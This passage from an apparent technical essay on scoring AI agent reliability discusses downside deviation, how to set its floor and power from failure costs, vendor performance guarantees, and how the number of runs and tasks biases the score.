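The worst fraction is harder to justify. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* notes that no field that uses CVaR seems to have a generally accepted way to choose it. B has the better CVaR for fractions below 40%, and A does for fractions between 40% and 100%, so a user with no reason to prefer 20% to 50% has no firm basis for choosing between A and B.

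CVaR also cannot show how much of the work is bad, because it covers a fixed fraction of tasks. If D failed on four tasks instead of two, its CVaR over the worst 20% would still be zero, while DD with a floor of 0.80 would rise from 0.36 to 0.51. CVaR also measures the worst fifth of tasks even when the agent meets the user's requirement on all of them. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on two tasks and always on the other eight has a CVaR of 0.95. For a user who needs 90%, DD with a floor of 0.90 is zero, since the agent has no shortfall. DD's advantage over CVaR therefore depends on the user having a real requirement to use as the floor.

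The dominance ranking requires no fraction or floor, but each model's position depends on the other models in the comparison. Adding a model can change the order of two already there.

No single score shows which tasks have changed. If an agent starts failing one task and stops failing another of equal weight, every measure in the table can stay the same. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares agents task by task across different settings, using McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. McNemar's test is based on how many tasks switched between succeeding on every run and failing at least one. The Wilcoxon test can also detect smaller changes, such as a rise from one success to two.

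## Where should the floor lie, and should shortfalls be squared?

Downside deviation (DD) depends on a floor and a power, and the user has to supply both. Costs can settle the floor. Suppose a person does a task for h dollars and never fails, a run of the agent costs c, and each failed run costs L in damage and repairs. Using the agent then costs c + (1 − p) × L on average, which is no more than h if

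p ≥ 1 − (h − c) / L

If the person charges $11 per task, an agent run costs $1 and a failure costs $50, the floor is 1 − (11 − 1)/50 = 0.80. An agent with that success rate costs $1 + 0.20 × $50 = $11 per task on average, the same as the person.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes an equivalent rule, which C. K. Chow proposed in 1970 for software that can decline to classify an item. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the software should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, so the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

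### What a failure costs

The floor depends mostly on L, which is also the hardest of the three costs to estimate. In the example, doubling L to $100 raises the floor to 0.90 and halving it to $25 lowers the floor to 0.60. Making runs cheaper lowers the floor much less, since it would still be 0.78 if they were free. If a failure costs less than the $10 that the agent saves, the floor is below zero and the agent is worth using whatever its success rate.

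Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call L the price of error, the payment that would leave the user indifferent between taking the money and suffering the mistake. They suggest more than $100 for medical note-taking and perhaps $1 for an online shop's search engine. For a medical diagnosis, they start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They assume that two thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, that doctors face one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. An error then costs $500,000 × (2/3) × (1/100,000) / (1/100), or about $333.

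Zellinger and Thomson also give a rounder figure of $1,000 for the same cost. If the agent saves $10 per diagnosis, the two figures imply floors of 0.97 and 0.99. Both figures leave out the harm to the patient, so a floor based on them mainly protects the clinic's budget.

People make mistakes too. If the person fails on 5% of tasks, the floor drops by the same five points, from 0.80 to 0.75.

Checking the agent's work lowers the floor much further. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, estimate the savings for an expert who tries a model, reviews the result and does the job personally if it isn't good enough. A failure that the expert catches costs only the price of redoing the work. If a review costs r, the agent pays when

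p ≥ (c + r) / h

With a $2 review, the floor is 3/11, or 0.27. GDPval's tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and graders took a little over an hour to compare finished pieces of work. If an hour were enough to review the agent's work, an agent that succeeded one time in seven would roughly break even.

This assumes the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten and each miss costs $50, the floor in the example rises from 0.27 to 0.46.

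### One floor or several?

Floors should differ between tasks because the cost of failure does. Suppose an agent saves $10 on each internal note it drafts and on each refund it issues, but a bad note costs $20 and a bad refund costs $200. The agent breaks even at a success rate of 0.50 on notes and 0.95 on refunds, so those are the floors. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on both tasks has no shortfall against a single floor of 0.80, but it is 15 points below the refund floor. If the two tasks are equally common, DD with separate floors is 0.106.

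Tasks with the same floor can have very different stakes. The floor is 0.80 for a job that saves $10 and risks $50, and also for one that saves $1,000 and risks $5,000. Falling ten points short costs $5 per run on the first and $500 on the second. Multiplying each shortfall by L converts it to dollars, and a user whose tasks vary this much should probably do that before averaging.

Some floors come from a rule instead of a calculation. Princeton's reliability tracker recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, as in aviation, with higher thresholds where nobody reviews the output. To check compliance with such a rule, a user needs the share of tasks below the floor, and DD adds only a measure of how far those tasks fall short.

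A supplier who can choose the floor after seeing the results can choose one that flatters its agent. Suppose a steady agent succeeds on 85% of runs of each of ten tasks, while an uneven agent succeeds on every run of nine of them and on 70% of runs of the tenth.

| Floor | DD, steady agent | DD, uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 0.95 | 0.100 | 0.079 |

The steady agent's supplier would quote a floor of 0.80 and the uneven agent's supplier one of 0.95. To stop suppliers from choosing the floor that suits their own agent, testers can fix it before the test or report DD over a range of floors. Zellinger and Thomson similarly recommend that users who are unsure of their costs find the best model for each plausible set of costs. The best model is often the same over a wide range. In the running example, a failure cost between $25 and $200 gives floors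 from 0.60 to 0.95. If one agent has the lower DD throughout that range, the choice of floor within it doesn't affect the ranking.

### The power changes the winner

Even with an agreed floor, the power can decide which agent scores better. Agent A has one task at 0.50 and nine at 0.83, and agent B has two at 1.00 and eight at 0.75. With a floor of 0.80, their lower partial moments are:

| Power | A | B | Better agent |
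|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (share of tasks below the floor) | 0.10 | 0.80 | A |
| 1 (average shortfall) | 0.03 | 0.04 | A |
| 2 (average squared shortfall) | 0.009 | 0.002 | B |

The order reverses at a power of about 1.16, so B wins under any power noticeably above 1. Squaring is only one such choice.

A user can choose the power α by deciding how many tasks that fall five points short would be as bad as one that falls 30 points short. The larger shortfall is six times the smaller, so it counts 6^α times as much. An answer of six tasks implies α = 1, and 36 implies α = 2. B has eight small shortfalls and A has one large one, so the user should prefer B only if their answer is more than eight.

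The power also affects which repairs a developer makes. Suppose two tasks have success rates of 0.60 and 0.40, and the developer has time to raise one of them by 0.20. With a floor of 0.80 and a power of 1, both repairs improve the score equally. Squaring gives three times as much credit for repairing the worse task. A power of 0.5 gives more credit for repairing the better task, because that removes a shortfall entirely.

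### When the lowest downside deviation costs the most

With the costs above, the user can check whether a low DD saves money. Agent C succeeds on 80% of runs of every task, and agent D always completes eight tasks and never completes the other two. Perfect routing here means giving each task to the agent or the person, whichever is cheaper. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) makes the same assumption by taking, for each problem, the lower of the cheapest model's expected cost and a human expert's fee.

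| Agent | DD, floor 0.80 | Cost per task, no routing | Cost per task, perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| B | 0.045 | $11.00 | $9.00 |
| A | 0.095 | $11.00 | $9.50 |
| D | 0.358 | $11.00 | $3.00 |

Without routing, every agent fails on a fifth of its runs and costs $1 + 0.20 × $50 = $11 per task. Only the mean success rate affects this cost, and DD gives different scores to agents that cost the same.

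With perfect routing, D, which DD ranks last, is by far the cheapest agent. D does eight tasks for $1 each and the person does the other two for $11 each, which averages $3 per task. C costs the same as the person on every task, so routing saves nothing.

Compared with using the person for everything, a user who routes perfectly saves L times the average amount by which success rates exceed the floor. For D, that is $50 × 0.8 × 0.20 = $8 per task. DD counts these excesses as zero, so it ignores the only part of an agent's record that affects this user's costs.

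When the agents' means differ, DD can also mislead a user who has no routing. At a floor of 0.80, it ranks the steady agent from the earlier example above the uneven one. The steady agent costs $8.50 per task, while the uneven one costs $2.50 because it fails on only 3% of runs.

The average shortfall, with a power of 1, has a meaning in dollars. Multiplied by L, it is the amount that perfect routing would save a user who now gives the agent every task: $1.50 per task for A, $2.00 for B and $8.00 for D. A system that sorts the tasks is worth at most that much to the user.

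### How well can users route?

Users can only approximate perfect routing, and how closely depends on whether failures are tied to particular tasks or vary between runs of the same task. Researchers usually score predictors of failure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that a predictor can have a high AUROC without being able to tell successful runs of a task from failed ones. An agent attempted two repairs to the web framework Django ten times each, and succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.50, because all ten runs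 get the same prediction. In the larger datasets they studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between runs of different tasks or different models.

For an agent like D, predicting the task is enough. Suppose a warning system flags a share t of the jobs that D will fail and, by mistake, a share f of those it would complete. If flagged jobs go to the person, the cost per task is

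$11 − $8 × (t − f)

For a simple yes-or-no warning, t − f equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that had an AUROC of 0.841 on new software tasks before the agent started work. At that AUROC, D would cost about $5.50 per task, which is well above $3 but half the price of C.

C fails equally often on every task, so the user would have to spot bad runs while they are in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 at comparing runs of the same task by the same model. If the person takes over each flagged run of C after the agent has spent its $1, a yes-or-no warning with a score of 0.55 saves at most 78 cents per task, and loses money if it raises too many false alarms. Better agents may make this harder. Across 17 models, failures of the weakest were fairly predictable from the record of the run, with a score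 of 0.83, but the scores for the two strongest were 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing.

Checking a finished run looks more promising, provided the user can hold back the result until it has been checked. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on three sets of research questions, with eight runs per question. Halfway through a run, no measure of the model's uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the model's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to agents changing their line of search, which makes earlier confidence irrelevant to the final answer.

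A score of 0.85 would cut C's cost to less than $6 per task. That is probably too optimistic, because Li and colleagues pooled runs of different questions. Some of the 0.85 may come from telling hard questions from easy ones, which doesn't help with an agent that finds all its tasks equally hard. The agents in Princeton's study, which stated their confidence after finishing, scored only 0.54 to 0.75.

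A router usually needs some test data of its own. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that adjusts its models' confidence scores using 100 sample questions and sends a question to a human expert when the models remain too uncertain. Such data is easy to collect for a user who repeats the same tasks every week, but someone whose tasks are always new has to rely on predictions from the task description and is closer to having no routing.

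### Where squaring fits

Squaring is justified if the harm from a task grows faster than its shortfall and the user cannot move the work elsewhere. It is exact when harm occurs only if two independent runs of the same task both fail. The probability of harm is then (1 − p)², so with a floor of 1.00, DD² is the average probability of harm, which is 0.04 for C, 0.05 for A and B, and 0.20 for D.

With a lower floor, a queue for repairs can produce a similar pattern. Suppose each task comes up 100 times a week and has its own specialist, who can repair 20 failures immediately. The specialist clears any further failures at a rate of one a day, so the first waits one day, the second two, and so on. The total wait for n queued failures is n(n + 1)/2 days, which grows roughly with the square of n.

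A task with a success rate of 0.75 has five failures too many and a total wait of 15 days. A task at 0.50 has 30 too many and a total wait of 465 days. B has eight tasks at 0.75, for a total of 120 days, and A has one at 0.50, for a total of 465 days. B is much better for this user, as DD indicates.

The result changes if the specialists can help each other. A and B each produce 200 failures a week over the ten tasks, exactly as many as the ten specialists can repair, so neither agent causes a backlog. DD at a floor of 0.80 describes the harm only when specialists with spare capacity on one task can't repair failures on another.

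Other harms accelerate less, or not at all. If a customer cancels as soon as the failure rate passes some limit, later failures do no further harm, and the share of tasks beyond the limit is the better measure. If each bad answer leads to a $50 refund, the loss is proportional to the number of failures, and the mean is enough.

### What guarantees pay for

Some suppliers of agents now promise to pay customers when results are poor. Intercom, for example, guarantees $1 million to each customer with more than 250,000 conversations a month if Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves less than 65% of that customer's conversations. Like the order 0 measure, the payment does not depend on the size of the shortfall. A customer receives the same $1 million at a rate of 64% as at 30%, and nothing at 65%.

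Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* explains the 65% figure as the rate that human staff achieve, according to the company's own studies. Under the cost formula, the floor should equal the human rate only if the agent costs as much as a person. If people resolved 65% of conversations and the other costs matched the running example, the floor would be 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45.

Fin's ordinary price is linear. PodRocket, a podcast, describes it as $0.99 per outcome, so customers pay nothing for failures. If Fin handles 250,000 conversations a month, one percentage point of resolution rate is worth about $2,500 a month in fees, whereas the point that brings the customer up to 65% saves Intercom $1 million. Intercom told the payments company Stripe that charging by outcome has focused the whole company on raising resolution rates. Per-outcome pricing gives Intercom a reason to keep improving above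 65%, which the guarantee alone would not. Intercom also offers new customers a refund of up to $1 million, but Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) ties that refund to the customer's satisfaction within 90 days and sets no floor.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses a linear payment with a limit. Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee* promises that Devin will deliver at least as much engineering value as the customer consumes. If it delivers less, Cognition issues free usage credits "to cover the gap, up to $10M":

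credit = the smaller of $10 million and (usage − value delivered), or zero if value exceeds usage

*AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026) explains how Cognition measures the value of its AI agent's work. An AI estimator reviews each session, decides whether it produced anything useful and estimates how long a human engineer would have taken. Code changes that the customer never adopts count as zero. Cognition converts the hours to dollars at a standard rate and, near the end of the annual contract, compares the total with the customer's usage.

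A squared penalty grows faster as the shortfall widens. Neither payment does this, and Cognition's stops growing at $10 million. Both guarantees also apply to totals, so good results on some work offset bad results on the rest. An agent like D, with an overall rate of 80%, would meet a 65% guarantee even though it never helps two customer groups out of ten.

The terms reflect what suppliers are willing to insure, which may differ considerably from what failures cost their customers. A supplier has good reason to avoid a payment that grows with the square of the shortfall. Still, DD would not help a customer with either contract predict next year's compensation.

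### Fishburn's utility function

Squaring could also reflect a user's attitude to risk. Peter Fishburn's model of shortfall risk corresponds to a particular utility function, which Manganelli (2006), in *Asset Allocation by Penalized Least Squares*, sets out. For a result x and a target t:

utility = x, if x is above t

utility = x − k × (t − x)^α, if x is at or below t

Above the target, each extra unit is worth the same. Below it, the investor loses the unit and also suffers a penalty, whose size depends on the positive constant k. The investor avoids risk below the target if the power α is above 1, seeks it if α is below 1, and is neutral if α equals 1.

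If the results are task success rates and α is 2, the average utility of an agent is

mean − k × DD²

*Risk Measures and Portfolio Choices for Gain-Loss Dependent Objectives* (Nikolai Chow, 2025) restates the link for investments, where choosing the lowest squared shortfall at a given mean is the same as maximising the average of such a utility. The condition on the mean matters here because the two agents' means differ. At a floor of 0.80, the steady agent has a mean of 0.85 and no shortfall, while the uneven agent has a mean of 0.97 and a DD² of 0.001. The steady agent gets the higher utility only if k is more than 120. A user with a k that large would rather see six tasks drop from 1.00 to 0.80 than one task drop from 0.80 to 0.70. Few users would have that preference, so DD should not be used to choose between agents without the mean.

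Manganelli gives a theoretical reason for raising shortfalls to a power of at least 2. Apart from ties, a ranking by mean and shortfall then never ranks an investment above one that dominates it in the third degree. This test is stricter than second-degree dominance, which a power of 1 already satisfies, and it allows for investors' tendency to become less risk-averse as they get richer. A power of 1 implies that investors are neutral to risk below the target, which Manganelli considers implausible.

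That argument is about large changes in an investor's wealth. A firm that gives an agent 1,000 independent jobs at a success rate of 0.80 expects to pay $11,000, with a standard deviation of only about $630. Unless failures tend to occur together, the firm has little reason to be more cautious than the average cost implies.

### How managers weigh shortfalls

Laughhunn and colleagues tested whether people dislike risk below a target. They recruited 237 managers from 53 firms in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands, and 224 gave usable answers. A computer program first offered each manager a choice between losing $10 for certain and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Some groups imagined that the money was their own, while others decided for their company, with stakes thousands of times larger.

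Both options have the same average loss, so choosing the gamble implies a power below 1. The program then varied the odds, adjusting the better outcome to keep the averages equal, until the manager had no preference. If this happened when the chance of losing $20 was 70%, the manager's power was log(1/0.7) / log 2, or about 0.51.

Of the 224 managers, 158 (71%) had an average power below 1, and half had one below 0.5. Only 21 had one between 1.75 and 2.25, so squaring described fewer than one manager in ten. One explanation comes from prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains and losses. As Chow summarises it, the difference between losing 100 and losing 200 feels larger than the difference between losing 1,100 and losing 1,200. Someone who feels this way will risk a larger loss for a chance to avoid any loss.

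Laughhunn and colleagues told one group of 75 managers that a loss of $20 million could bankrupt their firm. When the options included that loss, 48 of them (64%) avoided risk, compared with 34 before. The study's abstract describes the 64% as having switched, but 27 of the 48 had avoided risk all along. The other 21 switched to avoiding risk, and seven managers switched the other way.

The managers were not a random sample, their choices were hypothetical, and the target was always zero. They were also judging sums of money, whereas DD squares shortfalls in success rates. A manager might happily gamble with $20 and still believe that a customer who is let down half the time is far worse off than six customers who are let down slightly more often than they should be. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which power to use for agents, but it shows that we cannot assume users' preferences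 match the square. Its result on ruin suggests that large shortfalls deserve extra weight mainly where the user could lose something essential.

### Risk above the floor

Fishburn's utility function is a straight line above the target, so an investor who is safely above it has no objection to risk. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg (2000), in *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion*, warn that this allows "excessive gambles". In their model, the investor puts more into shares after both gains and losses. The investor's optimisation problem has no solution unless they add a level of wealth beyond which more money adds no utility.

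Success rates already have such a limit, since they cannot exceed 1. With a floor of 0.80, the indifference covers only the 20 points above it. Suppose one agent succeeds on 90% of runs of every task, and another succeeds on 80% of runs of half its tasks and always completes the rest. Both have a mean of 0.90 and a DD of zero. With the running example's costs, both also cost $6 per task, with or without perfect routing, so the user has no reason to prefer either.

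However, the second agent only just meets the floor on half its work. If a failure costs $100 instead of $50, the floor rises to 0.90 and that agent's DD becomes 0.071, while the first agent's stays at zero. Reporting DD over a range of floors would show this difference before the user had to choose. Reporting a range would not answer Berkelaar and Kouwenberg's objection for an agent that trades shares. Profits have no upper limit, so an agent scored on DD and average profit could take very large risks once it was ahead.

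## How many runs does the score need?

A downside deviation (DD) calculated from a few runs per task is usually too high. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of runs of every task and its user requires 90%. It has no shortfall, so its true DD is zero. A tester who runs each task five times will nevertheless record shortfalls on some of them:

| Successes in 5 runs | Probability | Observed shortfall | Squared shortfall | Probability × squared shortfall |
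|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7738 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2036 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00204 |
| 3 | 0.0214 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00193 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00028 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.00003 | 0.70 or 0.90 | 0.49 or 0.81 | 0.00001 |

The probabilities come from the binomial formula, which assumes that runs are independent. For example, four successes can occur in five orders, so their probability is 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 0.204. The last column adds up to an expected squared shortfall of 0.0043. Its square root, about 0.065, is the DD that the tester would report over many tasks for an agent that always meets the requirement. With 20 runs per task the DD would be 0.019, and with 100 it would be 0.002.

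The error arises because chance failures raise the total, but chance successes cannot lower it. A task with four successes in five runs appears 15 percentage points less reliable than it is and adds 0.01 to the total. A task with five successes appears five points more reliable than it is but adds zero. In a mean success rate, the lucky and unlucky tasks cancel out.

More runs help less when success rates are close to the floor. If the floor is 0.90, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 0.90 on every task has a true DD of zero, but its reported DD would be about 0.11 with five runs, 0.05 with 20 and 0.02 with 100. A five-run DD of 0.11 at this floor is therefore not evidence that an agent falls short.

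The bias also blurs comparisons. The next table returns to the four agents with a mean of 0.80 and uses a floor of 0.80.

| Agent | True DD | Reported, 20 runs per task | Reported, 5 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (0.80 on every task) | 0 | 0.066 | 0.137 |
| B (slightly weak on eight tasks) | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.156 |
| A (weak on one task) | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| D (never completes two tasks) | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 |

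D's score is correct for any number of runs, because its runs of a task never differ. With five runs per task, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.05 to 0.003, which random variation would easily hide. Scores based on different numbers of runs are also not comparable. For example, C looks worse than A if C has five runs per task and A has 20.

Five runs is a common choice, and Rabanser and colleagues used it in the Princeton study. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* concludes that about five runs are needed to compare agent configurations reliably, but its comparisons do not use a score that counts only shortfalls. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, ran each task 20 times. Twenty is a more reasonable minimum for downside deviation.

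### Why no formula removes the bias

No formula can remove the expected error exactly. The tester can't calculate it and subtract it, because it depends on the true success rate, which the tester doesn't know. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* recalls a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1950. A function of p can be estimated without bias from K pass-or-fail runs only if it is a polynomial in p of degree K or less.

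An estimate assigns a number to each possible count of successes, and its average is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the binomial probability of its count. Each probability is a polynomial in p of degree K, so the average is a polynomial of degree at most K. Simon Fraser University's *STAT 801* lecture notes use the same fact to prove that the share of successes is the only unbiased estimate of p.

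The squared shortfall, max(0, τ − p)², is zero for every p between the floor τ and 1, and positive below the floor. A polynomial that is zero over a whole interval is zero everywhere, so no polynomial can match the squared shortfall, regardless of the number of runs.

A floor of 1.00 is the exception. The squared shortfall is then (1 − p)², a polynomial of degree 2, and two runs per task are enough for an unbiased estimate. If F of the K runs failed, the estimate is

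F × (F − 1) / (K × (K − 1))

This is the share of all pairs of runs in which both runs failed. It follows from Lengyel's formula for powers of p, with failures in place of successes. For lower floors, Kolmogorov's theorem rules out an exact correction, but a tester can still reduce the error.

### Failures that have not happened yet

A DD can also be too low if the record doesn't include the worst that could happen. Kidd retells an example that Frank Sortino and Hal Forsey published in 1996. Japanese shares rose every year from 1980 to 1989, so their annual DD with a target of zero was zero, but in 1990 they fell 39%.

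The monthly returns showed more of the risk. Shares had lost money in 36 of the 120 months, though never more than 12% in a single month. With a monthly target of 0.08%, the monthly DD was 2.74%. Sortino and Forsey also fitted a smooth probability curve to the returns, which allows for losses between and beyond those observed. This raised DD by about a sixth, to 3.20%, which would have done little to prepare anyone for 1990.

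A third method, bootstrapping, came closer. It draws past months at random, with repeats allowed, and strings them together into thousands of simulated years. These showed a remote possibility of losing 42.7% in one year. Four months at −12% are enough to lose 40%, and the record contained no such sequence only because its bad months had not clustered. But bootstrapping cannot produce a monthly loss worse than the worst one in the record.

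A clean record on one task may be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent with a success rate of 0.55 succeeds five times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate below 0.90 at the same 5% level, a tester needs 29 runs without a failure.

Extra runs don't help if the test set lacks a type of task. Suppose one type makes up 1% of a user's work, and the agent always fails it but completes everything else. With a floor of 0.90, the true DD is √(0.01 × 0.90²) = 0.09. A random sample of 50 tasks has a 61% chance of missing that type, in which case the tester reports a DD of zero. If the sample includes one such task, that task makes up 2% of the test and DD is 0.13. The errors in DD² cancel out over many samples, but most testers draw only one.

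Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks* that such gaps occur in practice. They tested two of Amazon's supply-chain analysis agents on 72 known cases, then used software to generate 130 new ones. The new cases exposed 24 failures that the developers had not known about. In one, the agent wrote valid database queries that returned no rows for a whole class of questions. Manual spot checks had missed the fault because the queries looked correct.

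A tester who knows which types are rare can include several tasks of each and then reduce their weights. Five tasks of the 1% type would each get a weight of 0.2%. But 90 of the 130 new cases from the Amazon study would be hard to weight, because they came from simulated attacks and nobody knows how often real users would attempt them.

### Borrowing information between tasks

The upward bias comes from estimating each task's success rate from that task's runs alone. A hierarchical model instead assumes that the success rates come from a common distribution, which the tester estimates from all the tasks together. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a large number of coins, each flipped twice. A quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once on each side. Fair coins would produce these results, so nearly all the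 coins must be close to fair. A coin that landed heads twice therefore probably has a 50% chance of heads, not 100%.

Milletarì and Kundu use a hierarchical model for agents, but only to calculate the uncertainty of averages. To correct DD, a tester has to go further and adjust the individual tasks. The standard method is shrinkage, which moves each observed rate towards the overall mean. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) gives the formula:

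adjusted rate = (prior successes + observed successes) / (prior runs + observed runs)

The prior numbers express the evidence from the other tasks as a count of runs. Suppose an agent's success rates average 0.95 and vary only moderately, so that this evidence counts as 19 successes in 20 prior runs. A tester runs 100 new tasks five times each and sets the floor at 0.90.

| Successes in 5 runs | Tasks | Observed rate | Adjusted rate | Squared shortfall, observed rate | Expected squared shortfall |
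|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.0012 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.0037 |

For a task with three successes, the adjusted rate is (19 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 0.88. The observed rates give a DD of 0.073. Using the adjusted rates in the DD formula instead gives 0.004, which is far too low because each adjusted rate is only the middle of a range of plausible rates. Even for a task with five successes, there is an 8% chance that the true rate is below the floor.

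The last column allows for this by averaging the squared shortfall over all the plausible rates, which gives a DD of 0.022. If success rates follow the assumed distribution, the true DD across all the agent's work is 0.023.

The accuracy of the result depends on that assumption. If one of the 100 tasks is broken and fails all five runs, its adjusted rate is 19/25 = 0.76, which reduces its shortfall from 90 points to 14. Shrinkage can therefore hide the failures that DD is meant to expose. *Bayesian-Agent* notes that the observed rate can be more accurate for tasks near 0 or 1 when the prior doesn't fit. An agent like GPT-6 Astra, which nearly always either succeeded on all five runs of a desktop task or failed all five, needs a prior with most of its weight near 0 and 1.

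A tester can also apply shrinkage within groups of similar tasks. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by meaning and assumes every prompt in a group has the same success rate. That assumption is risky for DD because it averages away differences within the group.

Statisticians have also tried to estimate the distribution without assuming its shape. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces the problem to Frederic Lord's work on psychological tests in the 1960s. However, Tian and his co-authors prove a limit that applies to every method. With K runs per task, the results depend only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᴷ, however many tasks there are.

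If agents A and B each ran twice on thousands of tasks, with each agent's success rates in the same proportions as before, both would succeed twice on 65% of tasks, once on 30% and never on 5%, because their success rates have the same mean and variance. No analysis of those results could tell the agents apart, although A's true DD is twice B's. With three runs per task the results would differ, but so slightly that detecting the difference would take well over a thousand tasks. A precise DD estimate from two or three runs per task therefore gets most of its precision from the assumed shape of the success-rate distribution.

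### Intervals that resample tasks

A DD from a sample of tasks needs an interval to show how much it might change with another sample. The usual method is to bootstrap whole tasks:

1. Draw as many tasks as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and keep all the runs of each.
2. Calculate DD for the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

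*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses 50,000 such draws for its success rates. It draws tasks separately within each professional domain to keep the mix of domains fixed. It also keeps all the compared agents' results on each task together, so that an easy draw is easy for every agent.

Drawing individual runs instead would make the interval too narrow. *EpiBench* (2026), a biology benchmark with three attempts per task, calculates its intervals over tasks because repeated attempts at one task are not independent samples of the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. The standard error of the mean success rate was 0.073 when they grouped the runs by task and 0.025 when they treated all 400 as independent.

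This method assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the user's work. If the user only ever does those 20 tasks, chance variation between runs is the only source of error, and enough runs will remove it.

Bootstrapping does not correct the upward bias. For the agent with a success rate of 0.95 on every task, a test of 100 tasks with five runs each would typically give an interval from about 0.03 to 0.09, which excludes the true DD of zero. Also redrawing the runs within each task would raise the typical score from 0.065 to 0.106, because it adds the chance failures a second time. A tester should therefore reduce the bias before calculating an interval, or repeat the whole hierarchical estimate for each draw.

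### More tasks or more runs?

For a mean success rate, the best use of a fixed number of runs is to try as many tasks as possible once each. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves this from the variance of the estimated mean:

variance = (runs per task × variance between tasks + variance within tasks) / total runs

Because the total number of runs is fixed, each extra run per task leaves fewer tasks to test and makes the estimate worse. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for coding agents tested on rewritten versions of a program. In a simulation in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), making every call three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from dividing the budget according to a pilot test.

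Repeats make sense for a mean only if new tasks are expensive to prepare. The best number of runs per task is then

√(cost of a task / cost of a run × variance within tasks / variance between tasks)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on professional tasks, 78% of the variance was between tasks. Even if preparing a task cost ten times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task would be √(10 × 0.22 / 0.78), or about 1.7.

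The same advice doesn't work for a DD, because with one run per task the DD contains no more information than the mean. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 runs for the agent that has a success rate of 0.95 on every task, with the floor set at 0.90. The last column gives the chance that a random set of tasks includes none of a task type that makes up 1% of the work.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Reported DD (true value 0) | Chance of missing the rare type |
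|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.201 | under 0.01% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.065 | 13% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.019 | 61% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.002 | 90% |

More runs reduce false shortfalls, and more tasks reduce the risk of missing real ones. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for a measure of how language models grade answers. There, more items reduce the error from differences between items, while more repeats reduce the error from squared noise.

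A tester can ease the trade-off by giving some tasks more runs than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) first runs every task a few times, then spends the rest of the budget on tasks whose results vary. The estimated mean stays unbiased if the tester fixes the first stage's weight in advance. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robot control by GPT-6, gave extra episodes to tasks with unstable results. Its overall score varied less with 111 episodes than it would have with 126 spread evenly.

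Another approach is to stop testing a task once its success rate is known precisely enough, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine trials, it would have cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% with little change in the average scores. The software stops less readily when success rates are below 1%, because even one success at a dangerous task matters in safety testing. A reliability test needs that caution when success rates are near 100%, where a rare failure is easiest to miss.

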